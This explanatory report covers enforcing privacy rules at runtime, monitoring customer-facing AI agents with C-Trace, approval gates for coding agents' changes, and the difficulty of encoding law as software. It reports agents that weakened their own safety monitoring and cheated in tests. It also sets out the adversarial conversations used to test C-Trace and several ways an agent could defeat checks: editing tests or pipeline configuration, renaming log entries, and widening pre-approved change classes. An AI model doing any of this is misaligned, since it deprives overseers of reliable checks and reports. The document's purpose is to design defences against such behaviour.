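Suppose a request arrives and three ticks pass without a delivery. The system has not yet broken the policy, so the enforcer has no reason to intervene. A fourth tick then breaks the policy, and the enforcer cannot prevent ticks.

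The same happens to C17's request. The retailer is within its limit until 10:00 on 31 March and exceeds it immediately afterwards. Shutting down every computer at 09:59 would not help either, because a switched-off disk still holds the customer's data. The enforcer of R3 must be able to trigger the deletion itself.

### Enforcers that can delete data

Hublet and colleagues built such an enforcer for web applications in *Enforcing the GDPR*. It works with an environment called WebTTC+, in which the applications run:

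1. When a user enters data, a browser extension gives each input a unique identifier and records the purposes the user has agreed to.
2. WebTTC+ attaches the identifier to every value that the application computes from the input, including values in the database.
3. When the application tries to output a value for some purpose, the enforcer checks the identifiers attached to it and blocks the output if a rule forbids that use.
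4. When the user requests erasure, the enforcer calls a function that finds every table, row and field with the identifier, then deletes the contents or resets them to a default value.

If the application has shared the data with another organisation, the enforcer also notifies that organisation of the erasure, as Article 17(2) requires.

This design would prevent the fault in the customer export if the retailer ran everything inside WebTTC+. The nightly copies would carry the customers' identifiers, so the erasure function would find them without a list of stores. However, developers have to write their applications in the environment's own language, which resembles Python. The function can also delete only what is in the environment's database, so it could not erase an export to a separate cloud store.

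Hublet and colleagues adapted three existing applications: a microblog, a conference manager and a health record system. Code written specifically for privacy made up less than 10% of each. On a laptop, ordinary tasks such as posting a message took less than 75 milliseconds, up to about ten times as long as without enforcement. Computation inside WebTTC+ added at most 10 milliseconds, and waiting for the enforcer's decisions took 70 to 90% of the running time. A later overview by the same group, *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, gives the overhead as 10 milliseconds or less, which seems to leave out this waiting time. A person would hardly notice either delay on one page, but a job that handles millions of records might have to wait many times.

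The enforcer in that study, EnfPoly, acts when it receives an event. Basin and colleagues explain in the overview that two successors, WhyEnf and EnfGuard, can also act because time has passed, so they can trigger a deletion just before a deadline even if no event arrives. EnfGuard supports the widest range of formulas, including sums and counts, and a companion library connects it to ordinary Python programs with little extra code.

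For C17, EnfGuard could trigger the deletion from `analytics` shortly before 10:00 on 31 March. The retailer would be safer with an earlier limit, because clearing a month of dated copies may take hours.

Before it starts, the tool checks whether the formula is enforceable with the powers the retailer has declared. If those powers don't include causing deletions, the tool should reject R3. But companies declare these powers for each type of event, not for each store. Someone could truthfully declare deletion for `shop` and `support`, and the tool would assume it also works for a store the agent created last night. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet and colleagues leave it to a technical expert to confirm that the system can carry out every command.

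Basin and colleagues also describe a simpler tool, νActionGUI, for rules about purpose. Developers state which purposes the company has declared and which purpose each function serves. The tool generates code that checks every attempt to read personal data. In their example, a developer writes a function that displays a user's profile and also reads the user's event subscriptions, which the company may use only for recommendations. The program gets a default value instead. If a coding agent added such a line, the program would still get the default value, even if no one noticed the change.

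Sixty students implemented the privacy rules for an event management platform both by hand and with νActionGUI. With the tool they needed 33% less time, and their applications were 64% less prone to privacy violations. The tool can only block actions, so it could help with R2 but not with R3.

These studies used small applications. Researchers have monitored millions of log entries from the Internet Computer, a distributed computing platform, against very large formulas, but those formulas described technical protocols. As of 2024, Hublet and colleagues knew of no study of legal rules on that scale.

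### C-Trace: monitoring what an AI agent does with data

An application usually reports its actions in fixed fields, whereas an AI agent also writes free text. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, present C-Trace, which monitors the tool calls and messages of customer-facing agents but does not monitor edits to code.

C-Trace turns each step of a conversation into an event and adds two kinds of information: the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address, and the purposes it serves. It then checks four predicates:

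| Principle | What the predicate requires | Attack used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An event with personal data needs an earlier recorded consent for its purpose, unless the company relies on a legitimate interest | The user falsely claims to have agreed to marketing |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the company's declared list | The user asks the agent to export data to analytics |
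| Data minimisation | A tool call may contain only categories that are on the list for one of its purposes | The user asks the agent to add a birth date and identity number |
| Erasure | No event may disclose a person after that person's erasure request | The user asks for the address of an erased customer |

C-Trace blocks any event that breaks a predicate or, where the company has set this up, removes the offending data and checks the event again. It keeps one trace of accepted events and a separate audit trace that includes the blocked ones. Only the company's consent system can record a consent, so a customer who writes "I already consented yesterday" does not create one.

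Kahani and colleagues wrote the policy in Python, Rego and MFOTL. The Python version enforces the policy, the Rego version lets an auditor check a stored trace, and the MFOTL version runs in MonPoly as a formal reference. The Python version agreed with MonPoly on all 400 traces they compared and with the Rego version on all 720. This is good evidence that the three versions implement the same policy, but all three could contain the same misreading of the law.

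#### Four case studies

The case studies were a shopping assistant, an airline's customer service, a medical records assistant and a bank's identity checks. Each used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, with instructions to carry out requests without refusing. The researchers chose this setup to measure the monitor's protection separately from the model's own refusals. They tested each agent with 400 attack conversations. Half came from a program that reworded a few basic requests, and half began with prompts from public collections of attacks.

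Without a monitor, the shopping assistant sent marketing emails without consent in every consent attack. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that recognises personal data in individual messages, lowered the attacks' success rate only to 98%, because it does not track whether someone consented earlier. It worked better against attacks that tried to collect excessive data, cutting their success rate from 80% to 24% for the reworded attacks and from 100% to 6% for the public attacks. A simple filter for sensitive fields blocked nearly all harmless requests to the bank's agent, since identity checks need those fields.

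With perfect extraction, meaning that C-Trace had an accurate record of the data in each event, no attack succeeded and no harmless conversation triggered an alarm. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design. The monitor blocks any event that breaks a predicate, so it cannot miss a violation if all the facts are correct.

The more useful results come from adding errors to the extraction. The researchers made C-Trace miss some data categories, which let attacks through, and separately made it detect categories that were absent, which caused false alarms. The table gives the worst result in any case study. Attack success here covers only conversations in which the unmonitored agent had committed a violation.

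| Error rate for each category | Highest attack success | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

A false-positive rate of 16% would interrupt about one harmless conversation in six. Overlooked categories did not degrade the purpose predicate, because C-Trace takes the purpose mainly from a table that assigns one to each tool. The errors in the study were random, whereas a real classifier may fail repeatedly on the same language or format. The study used simple text patterns to recognise data, and its authors conclude that reliability depends more on recognising data than on the policy logic.

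Checking the predicates took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. A production classifier would probably add much more time than these checks do.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to judge 251 violations using the text of the GDPR. It agreed with their test of attack success in all the erasure cases but only 71% of the consent cases. They attribute the difference to real uncertainty about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent.

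#### What C-Trace would miss at the retailer

If the retailer's agent called a tool named "export to analytics", C-Trace could block the call because analytics is not a declared purpose. In the running example, however, the agent writes a program that copies the data every night without the agent. The agent's tool calls contain code but no customer records, and C-Trace does not monitor what the database does later. The retailer would need a monitor at the database as well.

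The erasure predicate is also narrower than R3. It stops an agent from mentioning an erased customer but does not check whether any store still holds the data. An agent could satisfy it by saying nothing about C17 while the old copies stayed in `analytics`.

### When the trace is incomplete

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed a method for auditing logs that lack some of the facts. They applied it to the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US law on health information. Each rule is written as a logical formula, and each basic statement in it can be true, false or unknown. Their program evaluates as much of the formula as it can and returns a shorter one containing only the unresolved parts. When the log grows, or a person supplies a missing answer, the program continues from the shorter formula. They proved that this formula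 always gives the same final answer as the original.

In one of their examples, a hospital's records department must answer a patient's request as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and Bob replies on day 11. The program can confirm that Bob works in the records department and that he met the 30-day limit. A human auditor must decide whether his message contained the right record and whether he could feasibly have replied on day 3 or day 7, the other days in the log.

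The retailer could treat "without undue delay" the same way. The monitor would check the 30-day limit, and a lawyer would decide whether the retailer should have cleared the stores before 5 March.

HIPAA has 84 clauses about sending health information. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 of them, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. The remaining 43 clauses depend more heavily on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious.

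Their method shows which judgements are missing, but it cannot reveal that someone made an erasure request which never reached the log. Whether a missing event hides a breach or causes a false alarm depends on its place in the formula:

| Missing from the trace | Effect |
|---|---|
| An erasure request | The 30 days never start, so the monitor misses the breach |
| A search result showing data in a store | The store looks empty, so the monitor misses the breach |
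| A search result showing that a store is now empty | The monitor reports a breach that did not happen |
| The withdrawal of a purpose | A forbidden use looks permitted |
| The declaration of a purpose | A permitted use looks forbidden |

False alarms are a nuisance, but somebody will investigate them. The other gaps can produce silent violations. The retailer can reduce the risk with a rule about the monitoring itself:

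```
ALWAYS FORALL s.
  in_inventory(s) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,1d] searched(s)
```

This requires searching every store in the cloud provider's inventory at least once a day. If the search program could not open `analytics`, the monitor would report the failure instead of treating the store as empty.

If the whole log stops, even this rule produces no alarm, because a monitor that takes the time from log entries cannot detect that a day has passed. It needs its own clock, which Basin and colleagues allow for in their 2012 model. The retailer could also compare the number of erasure requests in the trace with the number in its customer service system.

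### When a code change alters the log

A coding agent can disable a monitor without editing it, by changing the wording of the log. Most monitors depend on a program that translates log entries into the events in the formulas, and new wording can break that translation.

Arfelt and colleagues' translation program turned each "Retract application" entry in the Dreyer Foundation's log into a deletion request. If a developer had renamed the entry "Withdraw application", the program would have found no deletion requests, and MonPoly would have missed all eight undeleted applications. The program ignores entry types that are irrelevant to the GDPR. For a system that changes often, it would be safer to list the ignored types by name and raise an alarm for any type that is neither translated nor on that list.

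A code change can also alter the units of the log's timestamps. Basin and colleagues' limit of 2,592,000 assumes seconds. If the log switched to milliseconds, the limit would become about 43 minutes, and the monitor would report nearly every request as late, which somebody would soon notice. A switch from milliseconds to seconds would be worse, because a limit written as 2,592,000,000 milliseconds would become about 82 years, and the monitor would never report anything.

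The retailer can test for such faults before the merge by running the changed system on an invented customer whose data it deliberately leaves in one data store. With the test clock set forward 31 days, the monitor should report a violation. If it doesn't, the change has broken the log, the translation or the monitor, and the pipeline should reject the change.

### When the harm comes before the alarm

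Analysts may have been using C17's data for a month by the time the monitor reports the breach of R3. Deleting the copies ends the breach but cannot undo that use. An alarm after the event is even less useful for R2, because a disclosure is often irreversible. The retailer should therefore block undeclared uses before the query runs, as Policy Zones does at Meta, and reserve after-the-fact alarms for breaches it can still correct.

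If an enforcer that blocks actions fails or lacks a fact it needs, the system must either refuse the action or let it through unchecked. Refusing is safer when exporting data to analysts, but at a hospital it could keep a doctor from seeing a patient's allergies.

An enforcer that deletes data can also do harm. A faulty translation program could turn an ordinary account closure into an erasure request, and the enforcer would then destroy invoices that tax law requires the retailer to keep. A mistaken deletion may be permanent, whereas a mistakenly blocked query delays the analysts. A person should therefore confirm that a request is valid before the enforcer automatically deletes the data at the end of the 30 days.

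The trace also needs protection, because a detailed trace is another store of customer data. To check R3, the monitor has to keep a record that C17 asked for erasure, and C-Trace's audit trace would keep a blocked message along with any address in it. The retailer needs a legal reason to keep each item in the trace and a date for deleting it. It also needs to list the trace in the inventory that the monitor searches.

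## Approvals, change records and who may edit the checks

A monitor checks what a system does, but much regulation also governs how a company changes that system, including who approves a change, what tests come first and what records the company keeps. A company can therefore break the law by how it deploys a change, even if the software works correctly. R4 is a rule of this kind. The other four rules depend on it because an agent that can approve its own changes can also deploy a weaker check.

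### What four sets of rules require

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies that file annual reports with the SEC. Section 404, codified as *Management assessment of internal controls* (2002), makes management responsible for controls over financial reporting and requires it to assess them every year. At larger companies, the auditor must also attest to that assessment. The section does not mention software or *separation of duties*, the practice of dividing a task so that nobody can both carry it out and approve it, although people often cite it as the source of that practice.

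The practice comes from auditing. *Auditing Standard No. 12*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lists unauthorised program changes among the risks to consider, along with IT staff who gain more access than their duties need, "thereby breaking down segregation of duties". The audit firm KPMG turns this into three risks in *Internal control over financial reporting* (KPMG, 2025): a program change that nobody approved or that doesn't work as intended, a configuration change with the same faults, and the wrong people being able to install either. In another paper, KPMG traces many serious weaknesses in change management to developers who also have access to the live system.

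Under PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), a company with too few employees to separate duties may use other controls, and the auditor judges whether they are effective. An auditor who asks for a second approver is applying a widely accepted control, but a company could in principle satisfy section 404 without one.

Fewer companies may soon need the auditor's attestation. The exemption depends on a company's category, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed reducing the categories to two main groups, according to the share registrar Computershare. Management's own assessment doesn't depend on those categories.

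The SEC's *Regulation SCI* (Systems Compliance and Integrity; eCFR, 2014) is more direct. It requires stock exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading systems to test every change to a covered system before implementing it and to have internal controls over changes. They must also plan assessments by both the managers responsible for the systems and people who know the relevant law. Every quarter they report material changes, including planned ones, to the SEC, and they use their own written criteria to decide which changes are material.

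Regulation SCI defines a *systems compliance issue* as an event that causes a covered system to operate in a way that violates securities law or the organisation's own rules. Unless the effect is minimal, the organisation must notify the SEC immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when a responsible manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that the event occurred, so they do not start while a violation goes undetected.

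Medical device law takes another approach, which suits software that changes often. Since 2022, section 515C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. A later change that stays within the authorised plan needs no new application.

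Suppose a plan for software that detects eye disease lets the manufacturer retrain the model on images from the same type of camera. The new model must find at least 90% of diseased eyes in a fixed test set and clear at least 85% of healthy ones. A program could check both figures for every new version, but it could not establish that the test set represents the patients who will use the device, so the FDA has to consider that when it reviews the plan.

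UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers vehicle software in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates and must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each update, it must assess and record whether the change affects a system that regulators have approved, such as the brakes. If the change affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority that granted it. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions in each approved system before and after the update, with data for verifying that nobody has altered them. The vehicle's user must receive information about the update, and a failed update must leave the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state.

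A program can check part of each set of rules:

| Rules | A program can check | A person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Section 404 and the audits based on it | Whether an approval exists and who was able to install the change | Whether the controls as a whole are effective |
| Regulation SCI | Whether tests ran before deployment and the written notice met its deadline | Whether a change is material and whether a compliance issue has occurred |
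| FDA change control plan | Whether the new version meets the performance figures | Whether the planned changes and tests are adequate |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Whether the installed software matches the register | Whether an update affects an approved system |

These rules suggest how to build a gate for R4, though none of them covers the retailer's customer export. The register of vehicle software is the closest model because it ties an approval to exact versions.

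### R4 as a gate

The gate needs to know who wrote the change, who approved it, which version they approved and which version the pipeline is about to deploy. It can identify versions by a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. Changing a single character produces a different hash. In simplified form, the gate's rule is:

```
may_deploy(v) if there is an approval a where
    a.version == hash(v)
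    a.approver in reviewers
    a.approver not in authors(v)
    a.approver not in requesters(v)
```

The last line adds to the earlier formula for R4. If an engineer tells an agent what to build and then approves the result, the change history lists the agent as author and the engineer as approver, even though only one person has considered whether the change should be made.

Suppose the agent's export code now copies only three columns and has the hash `7c1e`. The agent later adds phone numbers, which changes the hash to `91ab`.

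| Approval on record | Version to deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent approves `7c1e` | `7c1e` | Refused, because the agent wrote it |
| The manager who requested the export approves `7c1e` | `7c1e` | Refused, because the manager requested it |
| An engineer approves `7c1e` | `91ab` | Refused, because nobody has approved this version |
| An engineer approves `91ab` | `91ab` | Allowed by R4, although R5 should still block the phone numbers |

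The third case is easy to miss. If the gate checked only whether the change had an approval, the agent could add anything after the engineer had finished reading.

Companies often approve changes too early. In one of KPMG's examples, managers approve a change before work begins, and the company tests it before it goes live. Managers can then reject a bad idea before anyone builds it, but their approval cannot cover code that nobody has written yet. An agent may write different code on each run, so the retailer also needs an approval of the finished version.

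When an approval covers only an exact version, any change that merges after the engineer's approval gives the combined code a new hash, so it needs a new approval. With dozens of changes a day, reviewers would repeatedly approve work they had already read. The retailer could keep an approval valid when the two changes touch different files, but this would miss cases where one change alters code that the other depends on. A compromise is to merge changes one at a time, rerun all the automatic checks on each combined version, and ask for a new approval only if a check fails or the changes affect the same data.

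The pipeline also has to link the hash of the approved source code to the hash of the package built from it. After deployment, it should compare the package hash on every server with the approved one, since Knight Capital's loss began with a single server that had missed an update. Changes to the job scheduler need the same controls, because an agent could stop the deletion program by editing its schedule without touching its code. KPMG lists unauthorised changes to scheduled jobs as a separate risk.

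An approval gate is hardest to apply in an emergency, because waiting for an approver may prolong the damage. But an emergency change can also add to the damage, as it did when Knight's staff removed the new code from servers that were working. The retailer could keep someone on call to approve urgent changes, with a full review the next day.

### The record of a change

For each accepted change, Mandl and colleagues propose keeping the starting version, the agent's instructions, the model and its settings, its permissions, the actions it took, the results of the checks and the final version. An auditor could then see why the company accepted the change without rerunning the model, which might produce a different result. The agent also needs its own account, because if it shared one with an engineer, an auditor couldn't tell from the record which of them wrote the code.

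A complete record still doesn't prove that the gate works. AS 2201 ranks audit evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It also states that the absence of errors in the accounts doesn't show that a control is effective. Similarly, if the gate blocked nothing for a year, everyone may have followed the rule, or someone may have switched the gate off. For R4, the strongest test would be to submit a harmless change without an approval and confirm that the gate blocks it.

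Good records can also save work. If an automated control passed its test last year, the auditor may rely on that result again after verifying that the control has not changed, provided that the company's controls over program changes, access and operations are still effective. The retailer's hashes would supply much of the evidence that a control has not changed, but they have to cover the data it uses as well as its code. The standard's example is an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. The deletion program likewise depends on its list of stores.

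### When one agent reviews another

R4 requires approval from "someone other than the author". Whether one agent can approve another agent's change under this rule depends on the rule's purpose.

One purpose of review is to catch mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer that catches 80% of these faults lets two faulty changes through. If the reviewer is the same model as the author and shares its blind spots, it might catch only 20% of them and let eight through. For this reason, AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* advises companies never to let an agent review code it wrote. A new session of the same model helps only partly, so AWS recommends a different model where practical. AWS sells tools for this work and reports no measurements of how much a second model helps.

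The other purpose is to stop one person from making a harmful change and hiding it. A second agent doesn't help if the same engineer controls both, since that engineer could instruct one to write the change and the other to approve it. A different person would have to control each agent, without being able to edit the other agent's instructions.

Auditors and standard setters have not settled whether one AI agent may approve another's code. KPMG's November 2025 handbook states that management remains responsible for controls that AI carries out, and should assign an owner to each tool and keep testing it, but its chapter on AI does not address approval between agents. Under AS 2201, auditors assess whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, a test that is awkward to apply to a model. Amendments to the standard that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave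 that wording unchanged.

The standard's treatment of automated controls doesn't fit a model well either. An auditor can rely on last year's test of an unchanged program because the program still behaves the same way, but a model may judge the same code change differently on two runs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative in February 2026 that covers the identity, authorisation and monitoring of agents.

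Madatha goes further than AWS and argues that one unpredictable component can't reliably control another, so every control should be ordinary code. AWS accepts model reviews because some faults, such as code that misreads the specification, have no pattern that a fixed rule could match. The retailer can use both ideas if the reviewing agent can object but not approve. A mistaken objection then causes a delay, and a missed fault leaves the retailer no worse off than having no reviewing agent, as long as the human approver doesn't read less carefully because an agent has already reviewed the change.

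Until an auditor or regulator accepts something else, the safest reading of R4 is that the approver must be a human who neither wrote nor requested the change. AWS also leaves the merge decision to a person in most cases, though it expects that companies may automate approval of low-risk changes as the tools improve.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

Every method described so far depends on files that define a violation: policies, lists of purposes, labels, tests, specifications and the program that translates log entries for the monitor. An agent that can edit these files can make a failing change pass. It might do this without intending harm, because editing a test is often the quickest way to finish a task.

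Current systems pose this risk. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), AI agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

Mandl and colleagues do not give the agent write access to the acceptance tests, the pipeline's configuration or the list of approved libraries. In their example, the pipeline also checks separately that the acceptance tests have not changed, in case someone set the permissions wrongly.

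Restricting a few files may not be enough, because many pipelines read their configuration from the same copy of the code as the proposed change. If the retailer's pipeline did this, the agent could delete the R1 check in the same change that the check would have blocked. The pipeline should load its rules from the approved version of the code. The agent must also not have permission to change the list of eligible reviewers, create accounts or give itself a different role.

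Companies seem to manage these files loosely. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files, which hold an agent's instructions and settings, from 10,008 public projects. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs the files came from different organisations. A flaw in one popular file could therefore reach many companies that don't know where their copy came from. Madatha also found that 58% of the files had never changed after someone added them, although some were new. Fewer than 1% set limits on what the agent may do, but Madatha treats that figure as weak because the program that searched for such limits was unreliable. Companies may also set these limits elsewhere.

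Madatha's remedy is to store a hash of each approved file and refuse to install any file whose hash doesn't match. A log records every change to the files, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the third of ten entries, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the fourth. An intruder who could rewrite the log might recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the agent cannot reach. Madatha tested the tool on planted violations, which it blocked or detected as designed, but has not yet studied whether it helps developers in practice.

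Each rule also needs a named owner. At the retailer, the privacy team could own R2, R3 and R5, and the security team could own R1 and R4. An agent may propose a change to a rule, but only the rule's owner can approve it.

### Reviewing a change to a rule

An owner who sees only the edited line may approve a weaker rule by mistake. Suppose the monitor keeps reporting late erasures, and an agent proposes raising the limit in R3 from 30 days to 90. Its explanation cites the two-month extension in Article 12(3) of the GDPR. The edit changes one number and cites a real provision. The owner could review it in four steps:

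1. Read the article as it stands today. The extra time is available only when it is necessary because of the complexity or number of requests, and the company must tell the customer about the delay within the first month. It also concerns the reply to the customer, not the erasure itself.
2. Find cases in which the old and new rules disagree. An ordinary request that the retailer completes on day 60 violates the old rule and satisfies the new one. For access policies, a policy engine's analysis tools can find such cases automatically. For R3, the retailer can run both versions on stored traces.
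3. Compare those cases with the article. It gives no extension for an ordinary request, so the owner rejects the edit. A narrower version might allow 90 days only if the record contains a reason for the extension and a timely notice to the customer, and only if a lawyer agrees that the erasure itself can wait that long.
4. Run the accepted version on known violations. The monitor must still report customer C17, whose data stayed in the analytics store after day 30.

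The first and third steps need someone who knows the law, and the second and fourth need someone who understands the system. Approval from both is therefore better than approval from one, and Hublet and colleagues similarly propose that a lawyer and an engineer write such rules together. The record should name both people and the version of the article they read. If a court later interprets "undue delay" differently, the retailer can find every rule that relied on the old reading.

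### What should reach a person

If a person reviews everything, the reviews may soon mean little. AWS calls this *consent fatigue*: people who receive too many requests approve them by reflex. It divides checks into deterministic ones, which always give the same answer for the same input, checks that rely on a model's judgement, and human review. For the customer export, the division might look like this:

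| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the new store encrypted and on the deletion list? | A deterministic check |
| Did an eligible person approve this exact version? | A deterministic check |
| Did the agent change anything outside its task? | A model, which reports its findings to the reviewer |
| Does the code match the written specification? | Tests and a model, then the reviewer |
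| May the retailer use customer data for analytics? | A person with legal responsibility |
| Which columns does the analysis need? | A person who knows the analysis and the law |

A human reviewer should receive the results of the other checks along with the code. AWS also suggests moving some of the human effort earlier, to reviewing a specification of what must change and what must stay the same. The question behind R2 is far clearer in a page containing the line "copy customer data to analytics every night" than in 300 lines of code.

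AWS gives no figures for consent fatigue, and there is little direct evidence on high-volume reviews of agents' code. As a rough guide, a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco by the software company Smart Bear found that reviewers who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually reported fewer defects per line than average. However, Smart Bear sold code review software, and people wrote all the code in the study. The study also counted only the defects that reviewers reported, so it could not show how many they missed.

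According to AWS, one agent can open dozens of proposed changes in an afternoon. Forty changes of 300 lines each come to 12,000 lines, which would take one person almost 27 hours to review at 450 lines an hour. Even slow, expert reading can miss errors. Legal experts had reviewed the DAPRECO formula on consent without noticing its errors.

R4 as written requires a person to approve every change. The retailer could relax it by borrowing from the FDA's change control plans. A person would approve a narrow class of changes in advance, and the gate would confirm that each change belongs to that class. The class might include corrections to website text if they touch no customer data, permissions, schedules or rule files and pass every automatic check. The nightly export would not qualify because it reads the customer table. Someone would have to be responsible for the definition of the class,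 since an agent that could widen it could exempt any change from approval.

The retailer can also test its reviewers by planting known violations, such as an export with an extra column, in a few of the changes they receive. It would block those versions from deployment whatever the reviewers decided. If they approved eight of 20 planted violations, the retailer would know that a signature in its records is weak evidence that a change complies, and that it should send reviewers fewer changes or give them more time.

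## Where legal rules resist formalisation

A gate can enforce only the rule that somebody wrote down, and that rule may misstate the law. In several experiments on turning legal text into code, people often made mistakes even where the law was clear, and often did not notice them.

### Fifteen attempts at one bankruptcy provision

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool for people in debt. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had some professional experience. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and student loans. A court can still cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

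One undisputed part of this task is that a tool must consider each debt separately, as courts do, because someone may owe all three kinds. Only two of the 15 tools did. Some stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user learned nothing about possible relief from a student loan. Others encoded a nonexistent loophole that let people escape debts from fraud by enrolling in school.

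Of the two correct tools, one came from the six mixed teams and the other from the nine teams of computer scientists. The study had too few teams to show that lawyers make no difference, but their presence did not prevent errors. Several law students explained the provision correctly, but errors arose when they gave their partners an outline or flowchart that did not cover every case. For example, an outline might not specify whether the tool should stop or continue after a user answered "yes", so the computer scientist had to guess. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the partners kept explaining the law and the code to each other, and the law student eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

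"Undue hardship" is harder, because the courts disagree about it. Most US appeals courts use a three-part test: whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, whether the situation is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. Other courts weigh all the circumstances. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six left the user to decide what it meant, two copied a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out.

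All six mixed teams saw the problem. Five solved it by applying a stricter test than courts do, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number, but courts have cancelled loans for people above that line. One tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges allow debtors small comforts such as keeping a pet.

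Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists but none of the six law students were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases.

The sessions averaged about three hours, so the study resembles a hackathon more than development at a large company. It also took place in 2021, before coding agents were in use. An agent could build the same tool in minutes, but if its instructions did not cover a person with two kinds of debt, it would have to guess too.

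### Clear words, different programs

Witt and colleagues measured how closely three legally trained coders agreed. In the first week, each coder worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, which cover research, criticism, parody and news reporting. Their encodings were on average 4.27% similar. The second week began with a two-hour meeting in which the coders agreed on the key legal terms, and the average similarity rose to 57.64%.

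The meeting may not explain the whole increase. In the second week the coders had more practice and worked on different provisions, about what copyright is and how someone infringes it, which may have been easier to encode. Similar encodings can also be inaccurate, since three people can share a misreading. After the meeting the coders still interpreted the law differently in ways that only a legal review could settle.

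Programmers can interpret even a speed limit very differently when they encode it, although the law only compares two numbers. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets, using data that a car had recorded on an hour-long commute. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the researchers who ran the experiment, puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets.

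The programmers had to decide whether to tolerate speeds slightly over the limit, and whether ten fast readings in a row count as ten offences or one. Traffic law had never needed to settle the second question, because a police officer with a speed gun normally takes one reading. Even with cruise control set exactly to the speed limit, the car exceeded it on hills. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the programmers did not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except one who would have added a personal exemption first.

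The same question applies to the retailer's monitor for R3. If customer C17's data stays in the analytics store for one day too long, the retailer could count one breach, 1,440 breaches (one per minute), or one breach for each dated copy. Article 17 of the GDPR does not settle which count is right, so two correct monitors could report very different totals.

Even step-by-step arithmetic can leave a choice open. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) programmed the Italian law that distributes seats in the Chamber of Deputies and ran it on the 2022 election votes. One step gives each constituency's leftover seats to the parties with the largest remainders, but skips any party that has already reached its national total. The law does not specify how to coordinate the calculations across constituencies.

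Suppose parties X and Y are each one seat short of their national totals, and X has the largest remainder in both North and South. X takes the leftover seat in whichever region officials fill first, and Y takes the one in the other region. Each party wins the same number of seats either way, but different people enter parliament.

Under one reading, reversing the order of the constituencies replaced six deputies with six others on the real votes. The reading that officials apply does not depend on the order unless there are ties. A third reading left two seats that no rule in the text could fill. Coppola's program matched the official result for 389 of the 391 seats it modelled, so programming errors are unlikely to explain these results. No single sentence of the provision is obscure, so lawyers reading it clause by clause could easily miss the ambiguity, which appears only when someone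 runs the procedure.

Writing such laws as code from the start would not prevent every problem of this kind. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines numerical rules in European traffic regulations and concludes that some of their unwanted consequences could also have gone unnoticed if the rules had been written as code.

### Why some legal rules have no complete checkable form

More careful work could have prevented many of these errors. Other difficulties lie in the legal rules themselves, and better programmers cannot remove them.

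The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the best-known obstacle to formalising legal rules in 1961. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the rule's author may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term *open texture* to mean that the application of a legal term to new cases is not settled in advance. A longer definition of "vehicle" does not solve the problem, because the new words have unclear cases of their own. Legislators often want this flexibility. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are deliberately vague, to allow for context and changing social norms. The GDPR's phrase "without undue delay" allows similar flexibility.

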